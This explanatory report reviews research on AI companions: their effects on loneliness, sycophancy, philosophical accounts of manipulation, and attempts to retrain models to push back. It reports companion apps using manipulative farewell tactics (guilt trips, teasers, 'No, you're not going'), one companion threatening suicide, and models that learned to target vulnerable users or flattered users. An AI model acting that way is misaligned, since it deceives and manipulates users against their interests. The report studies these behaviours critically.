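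People who discussed personal matters with the AI for four weeks ended up with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics (by 0.06 standard deviations). Compared with people who had talked to the AI only once, those who discussed politics were better off and those who discussed personal matters were no worse off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people who have emotional conversations miss a benefit but aren't directly harmed. This is tentative, because they didn't randomly assign people to have one conversation or four weeks of them.

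The team also looked at how each person changed over the month. Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it. The two usually rise and fall together, but in addiction people can want something more while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by how likeable and engaging a person found the AI, and wanting by how sad they were to part from it.

| Change over four weeks | Share of people |
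|---|---|
| Liked it more and wanted it more | 45% |
| Liked it less and wanted it less | 18% |
| Liked it more without wanting it more | 14% |
| Liked it less but wanted it more | 23% |

Roughly 25 percent of people who used a relationship-seeking version of the AI showed the pattern in the bottom row, compared with 21 percent of those who used a relationship-avoiding one. That is one extra case for every 23 people, or one for every 11 when the conversations were also about personal matters. These are trends in questionnaire answers over a month, not diagnoses of addiction, but they are still worrying for something that so many people use daily.

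Relationship-seeking and encouragement can occur separately. A companion can claim to have missed someone and still tell them not to resign tomorrow, and a formal one can encourage them to apply for a better job. But the steering vector changed both. As λ rose from −1.5 to 1.5, a slightly wider range than the participants had, the model's score on tests of sycophancy rose from 37 to 89 percent. Some of the attachment may therefore have come from the model's agreement rather than its show of friendship. This makes the finding on health less surprising, since the three-week trial that varied only sycophancy also found no difference in overall mood.

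### Other experiments

A companion might do more good by giving useful advice than by being friendly. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues tested this with 2,302 people in the UK (*People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 2025). Most talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked to it about their hobbies.

Two to three weeks later, 76 percent of the people who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the AI's advice. Even when the advice was consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming, more than 60 percent reported acting on it. But the people who had discussed a personal matter were no better off than the control group, who had talked about hobbies. Their wellbeing was slightly lower straight after the conversation, perhaps because they had been thinking about a problem, and about the same at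 the follow-up.

People who followed the advice reported larger gains in wellbeing than people who didn't, but so did people who followed advice about their hobbies. This correlation doesn't show that the advice helped, because someone who is ready to change their life may both take advice and start to feel better.

Luettgau and colleagues used a filter to catch dangerous replies, and only 0.09 percent of replies were potentially harmful. The finding therefore applies to ordinary, sensible advice from one conversation, which may be too little to change anyone's life in three weeks. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so both kinds of conversation could have helped equally.

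The 76 percent figure probably overstates the AI's influence, because it relies on what people said they did. In the control group, where the chatbot also offered suggestions, 60 percent said they had followed its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured a real decision instead. Participants chose how to handle a donation after talking to an AI, talking to another person, or getting no advice. They found the AI more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, yet donations were about the same in all three groups. The result shows that people can admire advice without acting on it, though a donation is a much smaller matter than a career.

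The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a longer experiment on how a companion's manner affects loneliness. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

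People given the engaging voice used the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for people given text. They ended up only about 0.03 points less lonely than the text group, on a scale from 1 to 4. People assigned personal topics ended up 0.03 points lonelier than people who could choose their topics, but slightly less dependent on the chatbot. The loneliness and dependence estimates adjust for how long people talked, which the voice itself affected, so they are less reliable than a simple comparison of the randomly assigned groups. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole experiment, but everyone had a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain the fall.

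*Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) included the comparisons missing from these trials. The researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted "Sam", a chatbot that listened, validated their feelings and checked in on them. Others texted a fellow first-year student they didn't know, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal.

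Loneliness fell by about 9 percent among students who texted another student and by about 2 percent among those who texted the chatbot Sam, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Writing a one-sentence journal entry each day reduced loneliness as much as texting Sam did. Students' mood was less negative after chatting with Sam than after journaling, but, as in other cases, the improvement didn't lead to a lasting benefit.

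The University of British Columbia's summary, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), reports that Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of warmth doesn't explain why Sam eased loneliness less. But students were more likely to respond in kind to a person. Ruo-Ning Li, the lead author, thinks this is what was missing, because with a chatbot "you never have the chance to give something back". That is plausible, but a simpler explanation is that a fellow student can become a friend, and two people who have just arrived at the same university have a lot to talk about.

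Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, found no significant change in people's social health or relationships after 21 days with a companion chatbot. Those who saw the chatbot as more human-like said it had affected their relationships more, but the researchers didn't control how human-like it seemed to each person.

### What happens to heavy users

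Evidence that companions make people worse off comes mostly from correlations. In the MIT and OpenAI experiment, people who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, saw other people less, and depended on the chatbot more. The analysis accounted for how lonely they were at the start, but the researchers assigned only the voice and the topic, and people chose how long to talk. A bad month could have made someone lonelier and also led them to talk to the chatbot more.

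The Character.AI survey that linked companionship use to lower wellbeing has the same problem. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August, gives the full results. Among people who came mainly for companionship, those who confided more in their chatbots reported lower wellbeing, even though confiding in other people usually goes with higher wellbeing. Most users who used the app more intensively reported higher wellbeing, but this didn't hold for those who came for companionship.

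People may confide in a chatbot because they are unhappy, and Zhang and colleagues accept that this could explain the link. They used chat histories shared by 237 users to compare conversations in which people revealed a lot with those in which people revealed little. Emotional distress came up in 61 percent of the revealing conversations and suicidal thoughts in 18 percent.

The finding about confiding is also fragile, because it depends on how the researchers identified companionship users. It appeared when they counted only the 12 percent who gave companionship as their main reason for using the app. When they instead went by how people described their relationship with a chatbot, 51 percent counted as companionship users, and the link between confiding and low wellbeing was no longer clear. The headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford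 Study Finds* (2026) is too strong, since a survey at one point in time can't show that anything got worse. Zhang's description of AI companionship as a "social snack", in another Stanford University article, fits the evidence better, because a snack can be pleasant and harmless without replacing a meal.

Surveys that follow the same people over time can at least show what came first. Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes one by Dunnigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, who questioned about 2,000 adults in four English-speaking countries four times in a year. Lonelier people tended to use chatbots more later on, and people who used chatbots more tended to be lonelier later on, so loneliness and chatbot use could each increase the other. But more chatbot use didn't predict weaker social connection afterwards, and PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely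 may exacerbate feelings of loneliness* quotes Folk and Dunn warning against drawing strong conclusions from an exploratory analysis.

A two-year study led by Aalto University had similar results. According to HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, people who sought emotional support from a companion got some short-term comfort but could drift away from important human relationships. None of these studies assigned anyone to use a companion heavily. An experiment could ethically ask heavy users to cut down instead, which would provide much better evidence.

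### Companions that did help

Some experiments have found benefits. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, measured people's loneliness before and after a session with an AI companion. It fell about as much as it did after talking to another person, and more than after watching YouTube videos or doing nothing. People also underestimated how much the companion would help.

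To find out why the companion reduced loneliness, the researchers compared an empathetic companion with an assistant that showed no empathy and with a much simpler chatbot. Feeling heard explained more of the fall in loneliness than how competently the chatbot handled the conversation. The validation that causes trouble in a quarrel may therefore be part of what comforts a lonely person, but the experiment doesn't show that the companion has to agree with them.

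In a further experiment, people used a companion over a week. The working paper concluded that the companion "consistently reduces loneliness", but the journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), describes only "momentary reductions in loneliness after use". This narrower finding is easier to reconcile with the results for Sam. Students also felt better after a chat with Sam, and the difference appeared when Li and colleagues asked about loneliness two weeks later. Momentary relief still has some value for a person who is alone at night with nobody to call.

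The best evidence for a longer benefit comes from a trial of Flourish, an app built to improve wellbeing. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to the app or a waiting list for six weeks. At the end, students with the app reported more positive feelings than the others (d = 0.33). Their loneliness had fallen faster, and their sense of belonging and resilience had grown more. Their mindfulness and general flourishing held steady, while both declined among those on the waiting list.

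Readers have good reason to be cautious about these results. Most of the gains were small and only just statistically significant. The app had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety, stress or negative feelings. Students with the new app may have expected to feel better and answered accordingly, and those on the waiting list knew they were missing out. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third, De Freitas, advises it and owns shares in it, although the researchers who collected the data have no such ties.

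The experiments disagree less than they seem to, because they compared companions with different things and at different times.

| Experiment | Comparison | Time of measurement | Effect on loneliness or social health |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Doing nothing, videos, or a person | Straight after use | Matched a person, beat the rest |
| Li and colleagues | A journal or a fellow student | Two weeks | Matched the journal, lost to the student |
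| Kirk and colleagues | A more formal AI | Four weeks | No detectable difference |
| Cachia and colleagues | A waiting list | Six weeks | Slightly better than waiting |

Flourish had the easiest comparison of the three longer experiments, a waiting list, and might have done no better than Sam if the students on that list had kept a journal. But its chatbot, Sunnie, also worked differently from the other companions. It asks how the user feels, talks briefly about it, and then suggests something to do, such as complimenting someone or going for a walk. Its designers wanted it to encourage connections with other people, not only with the AI. Sam listened and checked in, and Kirk's relationship-seeking versions tried to build a bond with the user.

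Cachia and colleagues suspect that these real-world actions produced some of the social benefit. They haven't tested this, and testing it would require two equally warm versions of the app, only one of which sends people to their friends. If they are right, a good companion might use a conversation to get someone to do something outside the app, which would also keep the conversation short. Students used Flourish for only about 5 to 20 minutes a week, so a company that judged it by time spent would probably think it was failing.

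This approach may not suit isolated people. Advice to compliment a friend is of little use to someone without friends, and most of these experiments recruited students or the general public. Dunn, who also worked on the experiment with Sam, told UBC that companions might be valuable for more isolated people, such as some older adults. In the Character.AI survey, people with few close contacts had lower wellbeing, and a chatbot's company did not appear to make up for it. That finding is a correlation among people who had chosen a role-play app, so it leaves open whether a better-designed companion could help people with few close contacts.

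## When does a tuned tone become manipulation?

A companion influences a user whether it talks them into going for a walk or into chatting for another ten minutes. Many users ask for some influence, so influence alone can't be the objection. Whether it is manipulation depends on how it works, and philosophers disagree about which features make influence manipulative.

### Two accounts of manipulation

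Persuasion, in the narrow sense, means changing someone's mind by openly giving them reasons they can weigh and reject. Coercion means leaving them no acceptable alternative, for instance by threatening them. Philosophers usually treat manipulation as different from both but have struggled to agree on a definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains.

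On one account, manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's reasoning. Subliminal advertising would be the clearest case, if it worked as well as people imagine. Read literally, this definition excludes guilt trips and exaggeration, because the victim of a guilt trip still thinks about what to do. But a looser version that counts every influence other than a reason includes too much, such as dressing up for a job interview. Several philosophers therefore say that manipulation makes a person's reasoning worse, for example by giving them a false belief or an emotion that doesn't fit the situation.

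In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence, which people don't notice and couldn't easily notice. They imagine someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. Friends who parade martinis in front of this person are using temptation, because the person can see what they are doing. Friends who quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol, knowing the person will read them, are manipulating the person, even if the articles are accurate and lead to a better decision.

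Suppose the companion tells the person who is quitting without a plan, "Good for you! It takes guts to walk away." The two accounts can lead to different judgments of this reply. On the reasoning account, it is at least borderline manipulation, because courage has little to do with whether the person can pay the rent, and the pleasure of hearing praise may make quitting seem like a better idea than it is. On the hidden-influence account, it depends on whether the user understands why they are being praised. They probably take the praise as an assessment of their decision. If the company trained the companion to praise people because praised users come back more often, the user has misunderstood the reason for the praise.

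Suppose the companion asks, "What would you live on next month?" This helps the user think, so it isn't manipulation on the reasoning account. But if the user's employer provides the companion as a staff benefit and has quietly arranged for it to discourage resignations, the same question counts as manipulation on the hidden-influence account, even though it is just as helpful. A reply such as "Your team will fall apart and it'll be your fault" distorts the user's reasoning, but anyone can recognise it as a guilt trip, so it counts as manipulation only on the reasoning account.

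Susser and colleagues accept that open guilt trips aren't manipulation. They argue that if someone recognizes a guilt trip and can resist it, giving in means acting on a bad reason, and if they can't resist it, they are being coerced. This fits poorly with ordinary speech, in which guilt trips and nagging are standard examples of manipulation. Other philosophers include these cases by counting pressure short of coercion as a form of manipulation too. It makes sense to check a companion for both bad reasoning and concealment, since checking for only one would miss some cases.

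Susser and colleagues also require the concealment to be intentional, but often nobody intends what a trained companion ends up doing. OpenAI didn't set out to make GPT-4o flatter people, and the models that learned to target vulnerable users did so without being told to. The philosopher Michael Klenk's definition fits these cases better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks manipulators influence people without caring whether their method reveals any reasons. A company that trains a companion for return visits and never checks how its replies affect people's thinking would be negligent in this way, even if it meant no harm.

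### Agreement is influence too

When a companion challenges a user, the influence is easy to recognise because the companion is trying to change a belief. Sycophancy is harder to recognise as influence because it usually leaves the belief in place or strengthens it, while gaining the user's trust.

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with an AI. One woman told her AI companion that she gave up easily when things got hard. It replied that retreating protected her from getting hurt and was "actually a very smart thing to do". She said she then trusted it more and asked for its judgement more often. The companion had not tried to change her habit, but it had gained more influence over her later decisions.

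A company can't avoid the problem by making its companion neutral about everything. The philosopher Marcia Baron describes manipulativeness as a vice of excess, that of trying too hard to influence other people. The opposite vice is failing to offer useful advice or to stop a friend from driving home drunk. A companion that only helps word the resignation letter may be closer to this vice than to good manners.

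### Changing minds with evidence

AI conversations can change people's beliefs, and they seem to do it mainly by supplying information. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers used 19 models and 707 issues, and compared the results with a control group that had no such conversation.

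In the first experiment, talking to GPT-4o shifted opinions 41 percent more than reading a 200-word message that the same model had written. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the shift from the conversations remained.

The researchers also gave the models one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to moral values, or presenting facts and evidence. Facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to moral values was less persuasive than the plain instruction. Each extra factual claim in a conversation was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. This fits Rathje and colleagues' finding that one-sided facts change opinions more than validation does.

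Giving people reasons is usually a respectable way to persuade them, but many of the models' reasons were false. Across all the conversations, 81 percent of the models' claims were accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other strategies. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions produced about 22 factual claims per conversation, and six or seven of them (30 percent) were inaccurate. In an average conversation, the AI made fewer than six claims, and about one of them (16 percent) was inaccurate.

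The falsehoods probably didn't make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Perhaps the models ran out of good facts when pushed to produce so many. If so, a developer might be able to remove the false claims without losing much persuasive power, though these experiments didn't test that.

A companion can give reasons and still manipulate its user. If it talks someone out of resigning with an invented unemployment figure, it has damaged their reasoning, even if staying is the right decision. The experiments covered public policy, where facts are plentiful, so challenges about one person's job or marriage may have less effect.

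### What happens when users say goodbye

The clearest evidence of manipulation by companions comes from the moment a user tries to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In each of three sets of conversations, 12 to 23 percent contained a goodbye, and among the longest conversations, more than half did.

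The team then used GPT-4o to play a user on six companion apps. In 200 conversations on each app, it said goodbye after four exchanges, and two of the researchers classified the replies. Across five of the apps, 37.4 percent of replies used at least one manipulative tactic. The rate was 59 percent on PolyBuzz, 57 on Talkie, 31 on Replika, 26.5 on Character.AI and 13.5 on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. De Freitas has a financial interest in Flourish, so it would be useful for somebody else to repeat the audit.

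To measure the effect on users, the team had 1,161 people chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. Jessie gave either a neutral farewell or a reply taken from the apps. People could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time stayed | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (neutral farewell) | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
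| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Neediness | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Fear of missing out | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carrying on as before | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

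The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some replies used more than one tactic. Appeals to fear of missing out kept people about six times as long as a neutral farewell. The paper's headline figure, up to 14 times more engagement, is much larger because people who got the neutral farewell did almost nothing afterwards. The most effective tactic added 82 seconds. Someone who fell for it every night would lose about eight hours a year, though it might well stop working on them after the first week.

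The teaser kept people talking without making them expect to enjoy it more. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, those who heard the teaser scored about 68 out of 100 for curiosity, compared with about 51 for those who got a neutral farewell. Both groups scored about 57 for how much they expected to enjoy continuing. The teaser worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so its effect doesn't seem to depend on a bond between the user and the companion.

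The other tactics often worked by making people angry enough to answer back. Many people also stayed out of politeness. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about three-quarters of them the person said again that they were leaving. An important weakness of the experiment is that the researchers told people when to say goodbye. Someone who actually had to leave would probably be harder to delay.

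Companies may have little reason to drop the teaser, the most effective tactic. De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people a short exchange with an imaginary companion and asked how likely they would be to stop using the app. The needy reply scored 70 out of 100 and the restraining one 74, compared with 46 for a neutral farewell. The teaser scored 43, although people rated it as more manipulative than the neutral farewell. A company that relied on complaints to decide which tactics to drop would probably remove the needy and restraining replies and keep the teaser.

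The needy reply can count as manipulation under the hidden-influence account, even though its guilt trip is open, because it also implies that the companion will suffer if the user leaves. If that is false, the reply is deceptive, and Susser and colleagues count deception as a tool of manipulation. The teaser also conceals its purpose. It suggests that the companion has something worth hearing, but it mainly serves to delay the user.

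Such tactics are older than AI companions. Susser and colleagues describe how Uber told drivers who tried to log off that they were just short of an arbitrary earnings target.

### Endless follow-up questions

Even before a user says goodbye, a companion can also make it hard to leave. Chen and Hiniker report that companions ended nearly every turn with a question. One man told his companion that he felt a bit down, and its reply cheered him up. The conversation could have ended there, but the companion asked whether he was feeling "a soft warmth, or just relief" and offered to sweet-talk him for a while. A woman said her companion always had something else to ask, whatever she told it. When another man left for school, his companion asked to hear all about it that night.

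Good listeners ask questions too, and motivational interviewing depends on them. A question is useful when it helps the user think, or when the companion needs the answer to give better advice. Ending every turn with a question, whatever the user has said, is much harder to defend, because its most reliable effect is to make the user feel rude for ending the conversation.

Conflict with a companion can keep people engaged, just as flattery can. When one woman tried to break up with her AI companion, it threatened to kill itself. Another user had based its character on a mentally ill character from a book, so the threat may have come from the role-play. Another woman's AI boyfriend would get angry and block her during arguments. She used up her free daily messages winning him back, and then had to pay for more.

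The study had 16 participants, some of whom had posted publicly about their relationships, so it can't show how common any of this is. Thirteen shared chat excerpts that they chose themselves. Chen and Hiniker conclude that companions are designed to hold on to their users, but the chats show only what the companions did, not whether anybody planned it. A model could also have learned this behavior from romantic fiction or from training on users' approval.

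### Does knowing the user make a companion more persuasive?

Susser and colleagues argue that hidden influence is more worrying the more closely it targets a particular person. Companions seem ideal for such targeting because they may remember months of conversations. But experiments so far have found smaller effects than one might expect.

In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version kept no memory between sessions, another received summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third received a profile based on a long questionnaire. People clearly noticed the personalisation (d = 0.67 with the summaries and 0.79 with the profile).

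Personalisation didn't make people more willing to take the chatbot's advice. After the first session, people using either personalised version were less willing to take it than people using the ordinary version (d = 0.35 with memory and 0.41 with the profile). People may find it intrusive when a chatbot seems to know them too soon, but that can't fully explain the result, because the memory version had nothing to remember on the first day. Both personalised versions also had different instructions from the ordinary one, which may have put people off. Willingness rose in all three groups over the week. It rose fastest with the profile version, and by the fifth day its gap with the ordinary version had roughly halved.

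The study found no detectable effect of personalisation on several other outcomes:

- People felt no closer to a personalised chatbot than to the ordinary one, although closeness grew in every group.
- They accepted no more of its impossible suggestions in a task about finding new uses for a household object.
- They didn't report confiding in it more or regretting what they had shared more.
- They were no more comfortable about asking a chatbot for advice in future.

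Two results hinted that memory had an effect. People who used the version with memory accepted slightly more of the chatbot's plausible suggestions in the household task (d = 0.17). The number of personal details in their messages also rose faster over the week, even though they didn't report confiding more. If that holds up, it is a good example of influence that people don't notice. But both results come from exploratory analyses, so they could easily be due to chance.

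The persuasion experiments support the same conclusion. Hackenburg and colleagues tried personalising models by giving them people's initial opinions and reasons, and by training them on personal data. On average, this added only 0.43 points to the shift in opinion, and no method added more than one point.

These results are reassuring about ordinary personalisation, but they don't rule out a serious problem. Akbulut and colleagues designed their study to detect effects of about d = 0.3, so it could have missed smaller ones, and it lasted only five days. Their chatbots also weren't rewarded in training for exploiting personal information, as the models that learned to target vulnerable users were. Personal information may have little effect until a company trains its companion for an outcome that the information can help it achieve.

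### Five questions

Product teams have to make decisions about tone before philosophers agree on a definition of manipulation. Five questions cover most of the concerns behind the rival accounts, and two invented cases show how to apply them. In the first, a user chooses the "blunt" setting on a fitness coach and asks it to hold them to three gym sessions a week. After two missed sessions, it says, "You said no excuses. That's two. Shoes on." In the second, a companion calls its user "darling" all evening. When the user says goodnight, it says it gets lonely without them and has a secret to tell.

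| Question | Blunt fitness coach | Sweet-talking companion |
|---|---|---|
| Did the user ask for this influence? | Yes, they chose the setting and the goal | They asked for affection, but not for help staying up |
| Would it survive being disclosed? | Yes, they already know why it is harsh | Probably not, if the secret is there to keep them talking |
| Does it give reasons? | Yes, their own goal and two missed sessions | Only loneliness and a secret, both probably made up |
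| Can the user switch it off? | Yes, by changing the setting | Only if the company offers a way |
| Does it stop when they want to leave? | It should, even if they are skipping the gym | No |

The coach does better although it is much less pleasant, so a harsh tone isn't in itself a sign of manipulation. The coach would do worse if it called the user pathetic, which gives them no reason to exercise, or kept messaging after they muted it. The companion would pass easily if it said, "Goodnight, darling. Sleep well."

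On disclosure, it is better to ask whether users would still accept the influence once they understood it than whether it would still work on them. The second test would allow too much influence, because in the warning-label experiment, people who knew that a chatbot was sycophantic were influenced just as much as people who didn't. Someone who learned that a companion mentioned a secret because the line adds 82 seconds to a session would probably object, even if the line still made them curious.

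An off switch also has to work. One woman whom Chen and Hiniker interviewed told her companion that she disliked how it turned every conversation towards sex. They argued, but the companion kept doing it. Users would also find a steering vector like Kirk and colleagues' hard to override, so a company that built one into a product could leave them with no way to turn it down.

The questions can also conflict. Suppose the user told the coach in January, "Don't let me talk my way out of it", and in March says, "Leave me alone, I'm not going today." If the coach keeps pushing, it does what they once asked but doesn't stop when they want it to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, in which a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend may be justified in manipulating her into sticking to her decision, but an honest way would be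 better. The coach can be honest by reminding the user once of what they said in January and then leaving them alone. This also partly answers the objection that challenge is paternalistic.

If someone says goodbye in a way that suggests they may kill themselves, a companion should try to keep them talking and put them in touch with a person who can help. Tricking them might even be justified if nothing else would work, because most philosophers think that preventing a great enough harm can outweigh the wrong of manipulating someone. That exception applies only to emergencies, so a company can't use it to justify manipulating users who are just saying goodnight.

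## Can a model be trained to push back at the right moments?

Developers can train a model to agree less, even when users press it hard, but it is less clear that they can train it to disagree only when it should. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes the most detailed public attempt. The company measured how often Claude gave in to people who wanted personal advice, then retrained the model on the subject that produced the most sycophantic conversations.

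### Where Claude gave in

The researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and narrowed them down to about 639,000 from different users. An automated classifier found roughly 38,000 in which someone asked what to do in their own life. About three-quarters of these concerned health, careers, relationships or money.

The researchers then used a model to look for sycophancy by checking whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. One of Anthropic's examples of a sycophantic reply is telling someone that quitting their job tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call".

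| Conversations | Share with sycophancy |
|---|---|
| All personal guidance | 9% |
| Relationships | 25% |
| Spirituality | 38% |
| User pushed back | 18% |
| User didn't push back | 9% |

Spirituality had the highest rate of sycophancy, but relationships came up far more often. They made up 12 percent of the conversations and had a sycophancy rate of 25 percent, compared with 9 percent overall, so they account for about a third of all the sycophancy (0.12 × 0.25 / 0.09 ≈ 0.33). Claude often agreed that a partner or friend was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. It also helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness when they asked it to.

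Anthropic thinks pressure from users is part of the reason sycophancy is more common in conversations about relationships. People pushed back in 21 percent of these conversations, compared with an average of 15 percent in other areas. But if pushback raises the rate of sycophancy by 9 points, six more cases per hundred conversations would add only about half a point, and the rate for relationships is 16 points above the overall rate. Pushback may have a stronger effect when people are arguing about a partner, or hearing only one side of the story may matter more than the pressure.

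The comparison between conversations with and without pushback is also slightly uneven. Claude can't abandon its position under challenge if nobody challenges it, so conversations without pushback have one fewer way to count as sycophantic.

### Retraining on difficult conversations

The retraining had four steps:

1. The researchers identified how people push back in conversations where Claude becomes sycophantic. Some criticise its first assessment, and others supply a flood of one-sided detail.
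2. They used these patterns to create synthetic scenarios, which are invented conversations, about relationships.
3. Claude wrote two replies to each scenario.
4. A separate copy of Claude graded how well the replies followed the company's written principles for the model, which it calls a constitution.

The grades are the reward signal. Suppose a user's boyfriend missed a dinner, and the user asks whether he is losing interest. Claude says that one missed dinner doesn't prove much. The user answers, "You're not listening. He forgot my exam too, and he's always on his phone."

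An angry user might well give a thumbs-up to the reply, "You're right, he has clearly checked out." Another possible reply is, "That sounds lonely, and I can see why tonight hurt. I still can't tell from here what he's feeling. Does he know how much the exam mattered to you?" The grader scores both replies against written principles, so the user's approval no longer decides which one training rewards.

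The grader can still be biased, because it reads the same one-sided account as the model it grades and, as a copy of that model, may share its blind spots. Its judgments also depend heavily on how the company words its principles. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study, AI judges rewarded inappropriate agreement when their criteria called for supportive replies.

### Starting from a conversation that has gone wrong

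Anthropic tested the new models on real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic, which people had shared through Claude's feedback button. The new model reads part of a conversation as if it had written Claude's side itself, a technique called prefilling, and then writes the next reply. If the earlier version has already told a user that their boyfriend has lost interest in the relationship, for example, the new one has to contradict what looks like its own statement. This is much harder than starting afresh because models tend to stay consistent within a conversation.

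In relationship conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Sycophancy also fell across personal guidance as a whole, although the new scenarios were only about relationships. Claude Mythos Preview, another new model, improved too.

In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. An older model, Sonnet 4.6, changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7's reply was a good example of calibration. It reassured the user that the texts weren't clingy, but challenged them by pointing out that they had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

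The halved rate applies to these deliberately difficult conversations, so it doesn't mean that sycophancy in ordinary relationship advice fell from 25 to 12.5 percent. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.1 (a document that reports a model's safety tests) describes a similar test for mental health and emotional reliance, using very long conversations that already contain bad replies from past models. OpenAI measures live use separately to find out how common the problems are. A company needs both measurements because a model that recovers well from bad conversations can still start too many of them.

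Anthropic acknowledges that the graders were AI models that may have misjudged conversations, and that staff checked only a small subset by hand. It also says many other things changed between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so it makes no claim about how much of the improvement came from the new training data. To find out, it could train the same model with and without the relationship scenarios and compare the results.

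The choice of conversations may also favour newer models. On a test built from older models' failures, a new model with different weaknesses would score better even if it made as many mistakes elsewhere. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a similar caution about a test of whether users can trick a model into breaking its rules. Older models did worse on it partly because the prompts were designed to defeat them.

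### Turning statements into questions

An easier method is to leave the model as it is and change its input. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested this in *Ask Don't Tell*. They started with 40 debatable yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They had a model rewrite each question in ten other ways, including as a plain statement, a belief ("I believe that...") and a conviction ("I am convinced that..."). Half of these versions contradicted the other half.

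GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each of the 440 prompts ten times. Two AI graders scored every answer from 0 to 15 by adding up ratings for five features, including flattery, excessive agreement and avoiding disagreement. Prompts phrased as questions produced almost no sycophancy. Answers to the other versions scored an estimated 24 percentage points higher, although most answers scored low, with a median of 1.

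Sycophancy was higher when a view was phrased as a belief rather than a plain statement, and slightly higher still when it was phrased as a conviction. It was also higher when the view was attributed to "I" rather than "the user". Sycophancy was more common on relationships and hobbies than on medicine and mental health. Relationships were also a weak point for Claude.

The team then tested whether rephrasing users' statements as questions would reduce sycophancy. In one version, the model turned the user's statement into a question and then answered it. In another, a separate model did the rewriting, so the answering model received only the question. For comparison, a third version just told the model to answer "without being sycophantic".

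Dubois and colleagues report each method's effect as an estimate b, which was 1.13 when the model answered the statement unchanged. In their statistical model, the odds of a higher sycophancy score, relative to the unchanged statement, are

relative odds = e^(b − 1.13)

| Method | b | Relative odds |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the statement unchanged | 1.13 | 1 |
| Answer "without being sycophantic" | 0.51 | 0.54 |
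| Turn it into a question, then answer | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Have a separate model write the question | −0.55 | 0.19 |

Both kinds of rewriting worked better than the instruction. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" also helped, but less than the instruction did.

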